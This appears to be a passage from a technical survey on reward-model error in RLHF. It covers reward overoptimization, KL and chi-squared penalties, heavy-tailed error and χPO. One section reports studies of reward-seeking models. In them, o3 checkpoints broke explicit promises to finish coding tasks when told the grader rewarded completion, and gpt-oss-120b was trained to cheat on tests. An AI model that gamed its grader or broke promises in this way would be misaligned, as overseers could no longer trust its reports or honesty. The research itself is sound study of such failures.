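They trained Tülu 3's 8B supervised model with PPO against 17 reward models. The table leaves out three deliberately poor ones. The benchmark score measures how well a reward model distinguishes good from bad responses, and the last two columns give the language model's average score on other tasks. Before PPO, this average was 54.1.

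| Reward model's starting point and data | Benchmark score | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B; Tülu comparisons, with or without Skywork's | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct; same data options | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B; Skywork comparisons only | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The reward models based on Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores but gave the worst results with PPO. The starting model affected the results even when the training data were identical. When trained on only Tülu's comparisons, with the same learning rate and number of passes, the Llama-based reward model led to a score of 56.4, and two Tülu-based ones led to 59.5 and 60.3. The responses and their sources were the same in all three cases, so importance weights would have been the same too, and even a perfect record of propensities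 would not have revealed the problem.

The Skywork result is harder to interpret. Malik and colleagues attribute it to a mismatch in prompts, since PPO used prompts from Tülu's comparisons. But switching to Skywork's data also changed the source of the responses and reduced the number of comparisons from about 270,000 to 80,000. The drop of 1 to 4 points therefore doesn't isolate the effect of a different response source.

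The Llama-based reward models were the best at choosing among 16 responses from the supervised model. This selection moves only ln 16 − 15/16, or about 1.8 nats, from that model. PPO can move further and search for responses that a reward model overrates, so a reward model may be accurate near the reference and still work poorly for PPO. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models score the outputs of their own base model slightly higher, though they did not show that this caused the PPO results. The gap remained with a weaker KL penalty.

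### Adapting without new labels

A developer can easily sample new responses from the current policy, but judging them is expensive. Ackermann and colleagues tested a method that generates the judgments automatically. It groups ten responses to each prompt by meaning and marks one from the largest group as preferred. On summaries, the method reached 57.1 percent, with a standard deviation of 9.7 points, below the 62.9 percent reached by ordinary PPO.

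Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, use new responses without labeling them. Their method, DIAL, adds a critic that learns to tell labeled and unlabeled responses apart from the reward model's internal representations. The reward model learns to make its representations of the two sets similar while still fitting the labeled preferences. This is meant to ensure that the features separating good from bad responses in the labeled set also separate them in the unlabeled set. In a test that transferred English preferences about legal advice to Korean, DIAL raised accuracy from 60 to 68 percent, close to the 69 percent achieved with Korean labels.

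They also tried it during reinforcement learning, on 227 prompts that test whether a model complies or refuses when it should. After each round of PPO, they sampled one response per prompt and adapted the reward model to these responses. Over three runs, the policy improved faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out prompts. The experiment is small, and every prompt has a clear right answer, so we can learn little from it about open-ended writing.

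Wu and Choudhury support the method with a bound that involves no propensities:

error on new responses ≤ error on labeled responses + (K/2) W₁.

W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the labeled responses would have to move to match the new ones. K limits how quickly the reward can change with distance. Unlike a KL divergence, W₁ stays finite even if the two sets have no responses in common.

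The bound as stated is missing the assumption that people rank nearby responses the same way. Suppose labelers prefer summary a to summary b. The new responses are a′, which is a with one invented fact, and b′, a near-copy of b, and people prefer b′ to a′. A reward model that scores a and a′ near 5 and b and b′ near −5 has almost no error on the old pair and an error close to 1 on the new pair, even though the distance between the two pairs can be arbitrarily small.

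Reinforcement learning makes this failure more likely because it favors responses that the reward model overrates. Making those responses look like the labeled ones could hide the difference that matters. Wu and Choudhury acknowledge that the reward model may learn such shortcuts, and suggest more varied target data. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* takes a related approach by giving the reward model the policy's hidden states, which change as the policy does. This too provides information about how the policy has moved, but adds no new human judgments.

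### Treating the reference as an estimate

The doubly robust estimator of Dudík and colleagues works if either the reward model or the propensities are right. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to comparisons.

They use π_ref to mean the policy that wrote the compared responses, and allow for the possibility that it is unknown. Their goal is to estimate how often people would prefer a response from a new policy π to one from π_ref. Let ĝ(x, y, y′) be the predicted probability that people prefer y to y′, and let z be 1 if the labeler preferred y₁ to y₂ and 0 otherwise. Each comparison contributes

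½ E_{y∼π}[ ĝ(x, y, y₁) + ĝ(x, y, y₂) ] + ½ ( π(y₁|x)/π̂_ref(y₁|x) − π(y₂|x)/π̂_ref(y₂|x) ) ( z − ĝ(x, y₁, y₂) ).

The first part uses predicted preferences, and the second corrects them with observed preferences. Suppose the data source writes A and B equally often, people prefer A to B 80 percent of the time, and the new policy always writes A. The new policy wins half the time against A and 80 percent of the time against B, so its true win rate is 65 percent. A preference model that predicts 60 percent for A against B gives an estimate of 55 percent. With the correct propensities, the second part adds the missing 10 points on average. If the estimated reference instead gives A a probability of 0.8, the correction averages only 6.25 points. If the preference model is right, the correction averages zero whatever propensities are used.

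When the source of the responses is unknown, Xu and colleagues fit π̂_ref to both responses in each pair, not only to the preferred one. But the derivation assumes that both responses are drawn independently from the same policy. Tülu 3's comparisons violate this assumption because its developers chose the best-rated response and then a random worse one.

The protection is also weaker in practice than in theory. Xu and colleagues clip the ratios to keep whole-text weights from becoming extremely large, but a clipped correction can remove only part of the preference model's error, even if the reference is right. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (2025) tests a related method and finds that performance falls when both component models are wrong. This could realistically happen in open-ended tasks, because neither human preferences nor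 an unknown mixture of sources is easy to model.

### Making the reference a logging policy

Developers can avoid guessing the propensities if they sample both responses independently from the frozen model that will serve as the reference, record the responses' probabilities at the sampling temperature, and send every pair to labelers without filtering. The reference is then the logging policy for the comparison data. The textbook *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that reward training doesn't require the comparisons to come from the reference, although comparisons from models close to the intended policy make the reward more reliable where it will be used.

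Known propensities don't keep the weights small once the policy has moved away. The batches that Ziegler and colleagues recommended can do that, provided the developers also record probabilities. Suppose batch j makes up a share s_j of the comparisons, and a policy π_j wrote both responses in each of its pairs. The probability of a pair in the combined data is

Σ_j s_j π_j(y₁|x) π_j(y₂|x).

As with the mixture inequality for single responses, no weight for the latest policy can exceed 1/s, where s is that policy's share of the data. If the newest batch makes up 20 percent of the data, the largest weight is 5. With the same number of comparisons as before, the second term in the bound of Ackermann and colleagues would then be about 0.026C instead of exceeding C. The limit applies only to the policy that wrote the batch, so weights can grow again as training continues.

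With this design, the logging policy is a known mixture, and the original reference is only one part of it. Before training on a new batch of labels, the developers can also check the reward model without importance weights by counting how often it agrees with those labels. A random sample of 1,000 comparisons measures this agreement on the current policy's responses to within about 3 percentage points.

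## Optimizing against reward error: when a KL penalty limits the damage

However often developers update a reward model, some error remains, and unlike the noise in a bandit log, it doesn't average out with repetition. A visitor's click is partly luck, but after showing an article with a 10 percent click rate 10,000 times, a news portal can estimate that rate with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. A reward model is a fixed function of the text, so if it overrates a summary by 2 points, it does so every time, and training makes such summaries more common.

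The error can therefore average zero over the reference model's responses but still have a large average over the tuned policy's. A KL penalty limits how much the average error grows during tuning if large errors are rare enough among the reference model's responses, and the proof does not require a logging policy.

### A bound on the average overestimate

Take a single prompt, and let e(y) be the reward model's overestimate of response y, which is the proxy reward minus the gold reward. For any λ above 0, define a distribution that multiplies each response's probability under the reference by exp(λe(y)):

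q(y) = π_ref(y) exp(λ e(y)) / M(λ), where M(λ) = E_ref exp(λe).

Writing out the KL divergence of a policy π from q gives

KL(π‖q) = KL(π‖π_ref) − λ E_π[e] + ln M(λ).

A KL divergence is never negative, so

E_π[e] ≤ [ KL(π‖π_ref) + ln E_ref exp(λe) ] / λ.

This is the change-of-measure inequality, which holds for every policy. It becomes an equality when π = q, a policy that departs from the reference only to favor errors. In the earlier two-response example, suppose A's score of 1 is pure error and B's score of 0 is correct. The tuned policy gives A a probability of 0.9 and has a KL of 0.368 nats. With λ = ln 9 ≈ 2.197, M is 5 and the bound is (0.368 + 1.609)/2.197 = 0.9, which is exactly the policy's average error.

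PAC-Bayes bounds use the same inequality, applied to distributions over rules, with the gap between true and estimated loss in place of e. In that setting, ln M stays small because the log entries are independent and the prior is fixed in advance. Reward models have no comparable guarantee, so applying the inequality to them requires an assumption about their errors.

One possible assumption is that errors on the reference's responses follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ. Their mean can be zero, because shifting all the scores for a prompt by a constant changes nothing in training. Then ln M = λ²σ²/2, and the bound is smallest at λ = √(2KL)/σ, where it becomes

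E_π[e] ≤ σ√(2KL).

This bound is 2σ at 2 nats and 5.3σ at 14 nats. Selection can come close to it. Picking the response with the largest error out of 16 overestimates the reward by 1.77σ on average, and the bound at that KL, about 1.8 nats, is 1.92σ. For errors confined to a range of 1, the same derivation gives a bound of √(KL/2), which Aminian and colleagues proved for rewards.

The shape of the error distribution matters more than its spread. The table gives the largest increase in average error that a policy can achieve at a given KL. The Gaussian and exponential distributions both have a standard deviation of 1.

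| Errors under the reference | 0.02 nats | 2 nats | 14 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.20 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| Exponential | 0.21 | 3.5 | 16.9 |
| Power law, P(e ≥ t) = t⁻² | No limit | No limit | No limit |

Where a limit on the error exists, the gold reward must be at least the proxy reward minus that limit. Suppose the gold reward and the error are independent and Gaussian, each with a standard deviation of 1. At a KL divergence of 2 nats, the policy that maximizes the training objective raises the average proxy reward by 2.83. At most 2 of this can be error, so the average gold reward must rise by at least 0.83, and it actually rises by 1.41.

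A developer who relies on such a guarantee has to know the error distribution far into its tail. At 14 nats, the worst-case policy makes errors of about 5.3σ, and the reference model makes errors that large only about once in 16 million responses. Nobody labels that many responses, so the Gaussian shape is an extrapolation at this distance.

### Heavy-tailed error

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. For such a distribution, M(λ) is infinite for every λ, so the inequality gives no limit. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that no such limit exists. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

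They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the gold reward and X is the error. Two of their theorems concern the reward's distribution under the reference:

- If the distribution is light-tailed, a limit on the KL also limits the average reward, which approaches the reference's average as the KL goes to zero.
- If it is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target, however high, and any KL, however small, some policy has an average reward above the target and a smaller KL.

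Neither theorem assumes that error and quality are independent. The theorems together imply that when the error is heavy-tailed and the gold reward is light-tailed, the proxy reward can grow without limit while the gold reward ends up no better than the reference model's.

The proof of the heavy-tailed theorem constructs the policy by raising the total probability of rewards above a threshold t to c/t and scaling down the probability of everything else. These high-reward responses then add at least about c to the average reward. The KL is at most about (c/t) ln(1/P(t)), where P(t) is the probability that the reward exceeds t under the reference. With a heavy tail, ln(1/P(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the KL goes to zero as t rises.

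Take the power law in the table. Under the reference, errors of at least a million have a probability of 10⁻¹². A new policy gives such responses 0.1 percent of its probability and otherwise behaves like the reference. Its KL is

0.001 × ln(0.001/10⁻¹²) + 0.999 × ln 0.999 = 0.0207 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.02 nats.

The policy's average proxy reward rises by about 1,000, even if each of those errors is barely above a million. The other 99.9 percent of responses are as good as before, so the gold reward hardly changes unless the rare responses are extraordinarily good or bad. Putting less probability on even larger errors raises the average more with a smaller KL divergence. Giving one millionth of the probability to errors near a trillion adds a million to the average with a KL divergence of 0.00004 nats. The first policy has a KL divergence of 0.02 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about a million.

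A stronger penalty doesn't solve this, because with heavy-tailed error the training objective has no maximum at any β. Holding the KL at a target value, as Ziegler and colleagues did by adjusting β during training, doesn't solve it either. Kwa and colleagues argue this informally by considering a policy that can adjust the quality of its responses, how often it exploits the reward model, and how extreme those exploits are. To raise the score at a fixed KL, the policy can make the exploits more extreme and offset the added KL by making them rarer or lowering quality. Once the score is large, lowering quality reduces it far less than making the exploits rarer does, so they expect the gold reward to end near the reference's level.

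### When light tails are enough

A limit on error doesn't by itself make the gold reward rise, so Kwa and colleagues also assume that error and quality are independent. If both are also light-tailed and quality has no upper limit, the gold reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as β goes to zero.

The formula for the optimal policy makes this plausible. It multiplies each response's probability by exp(U/β), which equals exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). With independence, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of quality, so the policy selects for quality exactly as if the reward model were perfect. The error only adds to the KL. (For this to work at every β, the tails must fall faster than any exponential, which is slightly more than the theorem's definition of a light tail requires.)

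The tail of the error also decides the outcome when optimization uses a score threshold instead of a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues consider an agent that chooses at random among responses scoring above a threshold, again assuming that error and quality are independent. As the threshold rises, the average quality of the chosen responses falls back to the reference's average if the error has a sufficiently heavy tail, and grows without limit if the tail is light enough. With the power law, a response that needs an error of 1,000 to pass becomes only 0.2 percent more likely to pass if its quality improves by one point, so the threshold hardly selects for quality. With Gaussian error and quality, each with a standard deviation of 1, responses scoring above 10 have an average quality of about 5.

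### The tails of two reward models

Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one based on Pythia 1.4B. Both scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, which were more realistic and up to 133 tokens long.

The scores looked approximately Gaussian for the small model on random tokens and for Starling on Llama's texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, because their tail was heavier than a Gaussian's and one outlier could indicate a heavy-tailed distribution. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the results on Llama's texts, because a chat model is a more realistic reference than random tokens.

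Sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, so they also used an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. The best text it found scored 2.24, but Llama's log probability for it was about −1,340. A policy that used this text 1 percent of the time would have a KL of 0.01 × (1,340 − 4.6) = 13.35 nats and would raise the average score by less than 0.03. Choosing high-scoring texts from Llama's own samples would raise the average score much more at the same KL.

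This is fairly good but incomplete evidence against heavy tails in these two models. Kwa and colleagues measured scores rather than errors, because nobody knows the gold reward. The error could be heavy-tailed while the score is light-tailed only if error and quality largely canceled out, which they consider unusual. Their search also covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible texts, and 16,000 samples are too few to tell us much about errors that occur once in a million responses. A policy 14 nats from its reference typically gives responses at least that rare under the reference.

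### Bounded rewards and dependent errors

Only finitely many texts of a given length exist, so their scores have a maximum and can't be strictly heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues accept this, but a distribution that looks heavy-tailed over a wide range can do the same damage. In the power-law example, capping scores at a million would still allow a gain of 1,000 with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats.

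A tight cap prevents the catastrophe, because if all errors lie within a range of 1, moving 0.1 percent of the probability can gain at most 0.001. But a bounded error can still ruin a policy that moves far enough, since √(KL/2), the bound on how much probability can move, exceeds 1 above 2 nats. In the earlier example, the reference gave a response once in a hundred million samples, and a score of only 2 was enough to make it the most common response. Clipping can also introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues point out that profits from trading stocks really are heavy-tailed, so clipping the reward would remove an agent's incentive to account for the size of the largest gains and losses.

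The assumption that error is independent of quality is harder to defend, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that it holds in practice. In their example, quality is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when quality is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The reward model is right on average at every level of quality, and its errors are light-tailed. But a score of 10 requires either a quality of 10, which is ten standard deviations above the mean, or a mediocre response with an error of 9 or more, which is only about four and a half. Nearly all the top-scoring responses are therefore mediocre. Kwa and colleagues say the average quality of these responses approaches 0 as the score threshold rises. The limit should be 1, because selection still favors the best of the mediocre responses, but average quality still levels off, as they argue.

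Optimization becomes harmful in this example if the error occurs only when quality is between −2 and −1. As β decreases, the optimal policy's gold reward first rises, because scores and quality are positively correlated under the reference. It then falls toward −1, below the reference's average of 0, as the policy concentrates on poor responses that the reward model overrates. So a reward model can produce overoptimization even when its errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality.

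Kwa and colleagues suggest that this kind of dependence explains why measured gold rewards fall at high KL, even though the reward models they tested looked light-tailed. They also allow that the reward models used in those measurements may have had heavier tails. Either way, they conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why reward fine-tuning succeeds.

### Which errors training finds

The theorems show that bad policies with high scores exist, but training may never reach them. Ziegler and colleagues' runs sampled 2 million texts. If their reference had the power-law error, the chance of drawing a text with an error above a million in 2 million tries would be about 1 in 500,000. The chance of drawing at least one with an error above 1,000 would be 86 percent, however, and training could progress from there to larger errors. Kwa and colleagues expect training to increase both the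 reward and the KL, not to find a policy with a tiny KL and an enormous reward.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study how errors affect training by policy gradient, the family of methods to which PPO and GRPO belong. Their theory covers a simplified case with one prompt, exact gradients, no KL penalty and rewards between −1 and 1. When responses share no features, training changes the logit of response y (its score before the softmax) at the rate

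π(y) × ( r(y) − average reward of π ).

Because of the factor π(y), errors on improbable responses have little influence at first. Shang and colleagues prove that if proxy and gold rewards differ only on a sufficiently improbable set of responses, training on either produces nearly the same policy up to time T, which is roughly the learning rate times the number of steps. But the maximum probability the theorem allows for this set shrinks as exp(−10T), or faster if the responses' features are large. For a set with probability 10⁻¹² and errors of size 2, the theorem guarantees that the two policies stay within 1 percentage point of each other only until T is about 2.3.

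Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and an initial probability of 0.1 percent, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10 percent, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is about −0.82. Training pushes up each response at a rate equal to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. This rate is 0.1 × 1.62 = 0.162 for the mediocre response and only 0.001 × 1.82 = 0.0018 for the best one. The policy therefore concentrates on the mediocre response first, and then improves very slowly because the gradient almost vanishes.

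If the reward model instead wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1, only the best response has an above-average reward. Training then moves directly toward it, though this still takes several hundred units of time. Shang and colleagues prove that such an error can save an arbitrarily large amount of time if the best response is rare enough at the start. The opposite error, giving a middling score to a common but bad response, can stall training even when the best response has the highest score.

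They found the same effect when training Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints at once. When the model initially satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, giving half credit for each could lead it to learn only the easier one, and rewarding only fully correct responses could work better. When both constraints were about equally hard, either scheme tended to work.

Predicting which reward model will work well is harder. Shang and colleagues trained four language models against 13 reward models each and measured the gains with another reward model as the gold standard. They then compared these gains with ordinary ranking accuracy and with an adjusted version that ignores mistakes on responses scoring below the policy's average. The adjusted version usually predicted the gains better, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4. Giving less weight to improbable responses didn't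 consistently help, so the theory's point about rare responses explains little of the difference between real reward models.

### Policies that model their grader

In this analysis, the policy finds overrated responses by sampling them. A policy that can work out what its grader rewards may not need to. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model, a checking program or a monitor. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for an odd number, but accompanying data show that the grader rewards even ones, and the model gives an even number.

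Such cases are hard to detect when the grader rewards what the developers want, because a reward-seeking model then behaves like an aligned one. Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing the model's beliefs. They fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards completing tasks over honesty, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set described the reverse. They then tested how often each copy broke an explicit promise in order to complete a coding task.

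They applied this to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model from a training run without safety training. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87 percent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards task completion, and 9 percent when they described one that rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. In 14 coding evaluations, the average tendency to follow the grader's preferred style also rose over the run, while the balance between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. Training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised the average shift toward the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

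The effect may not be general. The o3 result comes from a single training run, and *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not reproduce it on published checkpoints of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards.

Research on training dynamics tries to explain when such a tendency would spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The basic mechanism is already present in the formula for the optimal policy. Let z(y) be any measurable trait of a response, such as its length or its error. As the penalty weakens, the average of z changes at the rate

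d E_π[z] / d(1/β) = Cov_π(z, r),

the covariance between the trait and the reward under the current policy. A trait can therefore spread without causing high rewards, as long as it tends to occur together with them.

This has the same form as the selection term in the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on features inside a language model during GRPO training on school mathematics problems, and found that it accurately accounted for how the features changed. A feature's initial correlation with reward indicated the direction of its change but not the size, because the correlations changed during training.

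Covariance also gives a possible reason why varied training might favor reward-seeking. A habit such as formatting answers in a certain way raises reward in only some environments, whereas working out what the grader rewards can raise it in all of them. In a toy model from *Physics of RL*, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant even if it was very rare at the start. This effect depends on the model carrying over what it learns in one environment to the others.

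The change-of-measure inequality holds for every policy, including a reward-seeking one, but it applies only to the prompts on which the KL was measured and to the error of a particular grader. If a reward-seeking policy and an aligned one give identical responses to the training prompts, they have the same KL from the reference, so the penalty can't favor either. The penalty can distinguish them only if the reward-seeking policy also writes out its reasoning about the grader, because that text counts toward the KL. If the policy predicts on later prompts that the grader will reward something else, its responses can differ greatly from the reference's, however small the KL was in training.

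## Chi-squared preference optimization: what can be proved if the reference did write the data

Suppose the reference model did write every response that labelers compared. The exponential-moment inequality still gives no usable guarantee, because it depends on errors too rare to sample. However, labels can establish the reward model's mean squared error on the kind of responses labelers saw, and a guarantee can be built on that error if the KL penalty is replaced with a chi-squared penalty.

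### A bound from the mean squared error

Let e(y) again be the reward model's overestimate of response y, and let μ be the distribution of the compared responses. If μ gives some probability to everything that π might write, the average error under π is

E_π[e] = E_μ[ (π/μ) e ].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two average squares. The average of (π/μ)² under μ is 1 + χ²(π‖μ), so

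E_π[e] ≤ √( (1 + χ²(π‖μ)) · E_μ[e²] ).

In the two-response example where A's score of 1 was pure error, using the reference as μ gives 1 + χ² = 1.64 and a mean squared error of 0.5. The bound on the average error is then √(1.64 × 0.5) ≈ 0.906, just above the actual value of 0.9.

Applying the same argument to π/μ − 1 limits the increase in average error to √(χ²(π‖μ) · Var_μ(e)). This bound requires the errors to have finite variance, but not light tails. Suppose an error exceeds t with probability t⁻³ for every t above 1. The exponential moment is infinite, so no limit on KL bounds the average error. But the variance is 0.75, so a policy with a chi-squared divergence of 1 can raise the average error by at most 0.87.

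This generality makes the bound weak for policies that move far from the reference. The chi-squared divergence is always at least e^KL − 1. OpenAI's final 6.7B summarization policy ended up at a KL of 14 nats, where the factor √(1 + χ²) is at least e⁷, or about 1,100. To guarantee an average overestimate below 0.1, the reward model's typical error on its own data would have to be below 0.0001.

π_ref appears nowhere in the derivation. The divergence runs to whichever distribution the mean squared error describes, and a penalty toward π_ref limits it only if π_ref is that distribution or, by the mixture inequality, wrote a decent share of it.

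### A penalty that outgrows the error

Write ε for the typical error √E_μ[e²], and u for √χ². The bound on the average error is then at most ε + εu. A penalty of β times the chi-squared divergence subtracts βu², and

εu − βu² ≤ ε²/(4β)

for every u. However far the policy moves, it can gain only a limited amount from errors after paying the penalty.

A KL penalty has no such property. A reward model with a typical error of 0.01 could overrate one response in 1.2 million by 11 points and score all the others correctly. A policy that writes only such responses has a KL divergence of 14 nats from μ. With β = 0.1, the penalty is only 1.4, while the error adds 11 points to the policy's reward.

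Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into a training method in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. In their setting, the reference samples both responses in each pair independently, and labelers choose between them according to the Bradley–Terry model with a true reward between 0 and R_max. They judge the trained policy by its true reward, without subtracting a penalty.

The method, χPO, modifies direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO takes the formula for the optimal KL-penalized policy and solves it for the reward:

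r(x, y) = β ln( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β ln Z(x).

The last term is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels, and the policy can act as its own reward model. Training minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss with β ln(π/π_ref) in place of r. χPO replaces the function ln z, where z is the ratio π/π_ref, with

z + ln z,

and clips the resulting reward differences at ±2R_max. This corresponds to penalizing half the chi-squared divergence plus the KL divergence. The chi-squared part produces the guarantee. The KL part keeps every probability above zero, without which the formula could not be solved for the reward, and any positive weight on it will do.

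In the earlier example with β = 0.1, a response that the reference gives once in a hundred million samples reached a probability of 83 percent under a KL penalty. Under χPO's penalty, it becomes about 18 times more common, so it still appears less than once in five million samples. In general, χPO's optimum multiplies a response's probability by at most about 1 + R_max/β, whereas the KL-penalized optimum can multiply it by up to about exp(R_max/β).

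Let J be the average true reward, π̂ the trained policy, and π′ any policy we would like to match. Huang and colleagues prove that with n comparisons, a suitable β and probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π′) − J(π̂) ≤ O( V e^(2R_max) √( C(π′) ln(|Π|/δ) / n ) ).

Here C(π′) = 1 + χ²(π′‖π_ref) is the coverage of π′, V bounds the range of the policies' implied rewards, and |Π| is the number of policies in the class, which must contain the optimum of the penalized objective. This is a single-policy coverage guarantee, because it depends on how well the data cover π′ but not on how well they cover other policies. The reference's own coverage is 1, so the trained policy can't end up much worse than the reference once n is large enough.

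For a real language model, the bound is useful mainly for describing how errors scale. With a billion 16-bit parameters, ln|Π| is about 11 billion, far more than the number of comparisons in any preference dataset. The best β also depends on C(π′). A developer who doesn't know C(π′) can still get a guarantee, but it grows with C(π′) instead of its square root.

The guarantee also depends on the Bradley–Terry assumption. If preferences can be cyclic, so that people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a policy has to do well against responses that the data may not contain. Huang and colleagues construct two such problems, with different preferences, in which the reference covers an ideal policy well. Any algorithm falls short by at least 1/8 on one of them, however many comparisons it has.

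### How badly a KL penalty can do

They also construct a case where the KL penalty does poorly even though the reference wrote all the data. A prompt has four possible responses. The reference gives A probability 1/2, B and C 1/(2n) each, and D the rest. The reward is 0.5 for A, 1 for B, and 0 for C and D. The learner is given all of this except which of B and C has reward 1.

A dataset of n comparisons contains 2n responses. Roughly 14 percent of such datasets contain neither B nor C, however large n is, and the reward model may then assign B's reward to C. No method can find B from such data, but a good one should match the policy with a coverage of 2 that always answers A. With n = 1,000 and β = 1/√n, or 0.032, the KL-penalized optimum answers C 99.99 percent of the time, while χPO's optimum answers C 0.8 percent of the time.

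For this prompt alone, the KL penalty works if β is larger. At β = 0.14, the policy loses only 0.03 of reward compared with always answering A. Huang and colleagues therefore add another prompt, where A is better than the alternatives by a margin that shrinks like 1/ln n. A β large enough to keep the policy away from C is too large for it to choose A reliably on the added prompt. The table shows the average loss for datasets without B and C, with the margin set to 1/(2 ln n).

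| Comparisons | KL penalty, best β | χPO, β = 1/√n |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.028 | 0.010 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0072 | 0.00006 |

The KL penalty doesn't fail completely at every β. When β is at most 1/(2 ln n), the loss stays above a fixed constant however large the number of comparisons, n, is. For larger β, the loss is at least a constant divided by ln n, so halving this bound requires squaring n. Halving an error proportional to 1/√n requires only four times as many comparisons. The result also covers DPO with an added imitation term, which other researchers had proposed as a remedy for overoptimization.

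### χPO in practice

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on Reddit summaries, using a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. GPT-4o judged the results against a baseline. The table gives win rates in percent, averaged over three runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
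| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

χPO was much more forgiving of a small β and of long training. Part of this is built into the comparison, since the same β means a stronger penalty in χPO, and its policies stayed closer to the reference in KL as well. At each method's best setting, the difference is 0.7 points, which is within the margin of error.

The experiments also don't satisfy the theorem's main assumption. The comparisons came from OpenAI's summarization project, and the reference, a Pythia model, wrote none of the summaries being compared. χPO's robustness here is encouraging, but the theorem can't explain it.

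### Offline and online methods need different coverage

χPO belongs to a family of methods based on pessimism, which means rating each option near the low end of what the data allow. According to Huang and colleagues, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao had already proved in 2023 that a pessimistic method achieves single-policy coverage when rewards are linear in known features. The same work showed that without pessimism, performance depends on the coverage of all policies. Linear rewards make uncertainty easy to compute. For a neural network it is hard to compute, and the chi-squared divergence serves as a substitute.

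Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, ask whether it matters where a method applies its KL penalty. They too assume that the reference wrote the comparisons. DPO's loss involves only compared responses, so it doesn't directly restrain the policy on other responses. Suppose the reference writes only the first two of three possible responses. DPO can fit the rewards of those two almost perfectly while making both slightly less likely than it should. The leftover probability goes to the third response, which makes the KL from the reference infinite. Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage, meaning a limit on π/π_ref for every policy and every response, to rule this out.

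Reinforcement learning against a reward model samples the policy's own responses and applies the penalty to them. If all scores lie between −R′ and R′, the KL of the resulting policy is at most 2R′/β. Its shortfall is then at most proportional to

C_KL √E_ref[e²],

where C_KL is the largest ratio π/π_ref that any policy within that KL can reach. This is a real advantage of penalizing fresh samples. However, C_KL can be astronomically large, as Song and colleagues point out, because a small KL doesn't rule out enormous ratios. They therefore have to assume that C_KL is moderate, and they conjecture that the KL penalty can't achieve a single-policy guarantee.

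They also tested a hybrid that combines DPO with a KL penalty on fresh, unlabeled samples. On Reddit summaries with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, the win rate rose from 42.2 to 46.4 percent and the KL fell from 44.9 to 27.1 nats. Even at 27 nats, 1 + χ² is at least 500 billion, so the chi-squared bound is vacuous for the hybrid too.

Coverage doesn't explain the whole gap between online and offline methods. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained policies with the same loss function, either on a fixed dataset or on the policy's own samples, labeled by a learned preference model. They used a larger preference model in place of human judges. On all four datasets, online training generally gave better results at the same KL divergence from the starting model.

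Tang and colleagues then saved everything the online runs had generated, shuffled it, and used it for offline training. The shuffled data had exactly the same coverage as the online run, but it improved offline training very little on three of the four datasets. Light shuffling did no harm, which suggests that the advantage of online training came from learning on responses close to the current policy. Replacing the offline data with responses from the best online policies didn't close the gap either. Data resembling the starting policy's own output did help, which gives some practical support for sampling the compared responses from the reference. The researchers also found that the preference model's accuracy fell as the online policy moved away from the original data, which the chi-squared bound allows.

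### When nobody knows who wrote the data

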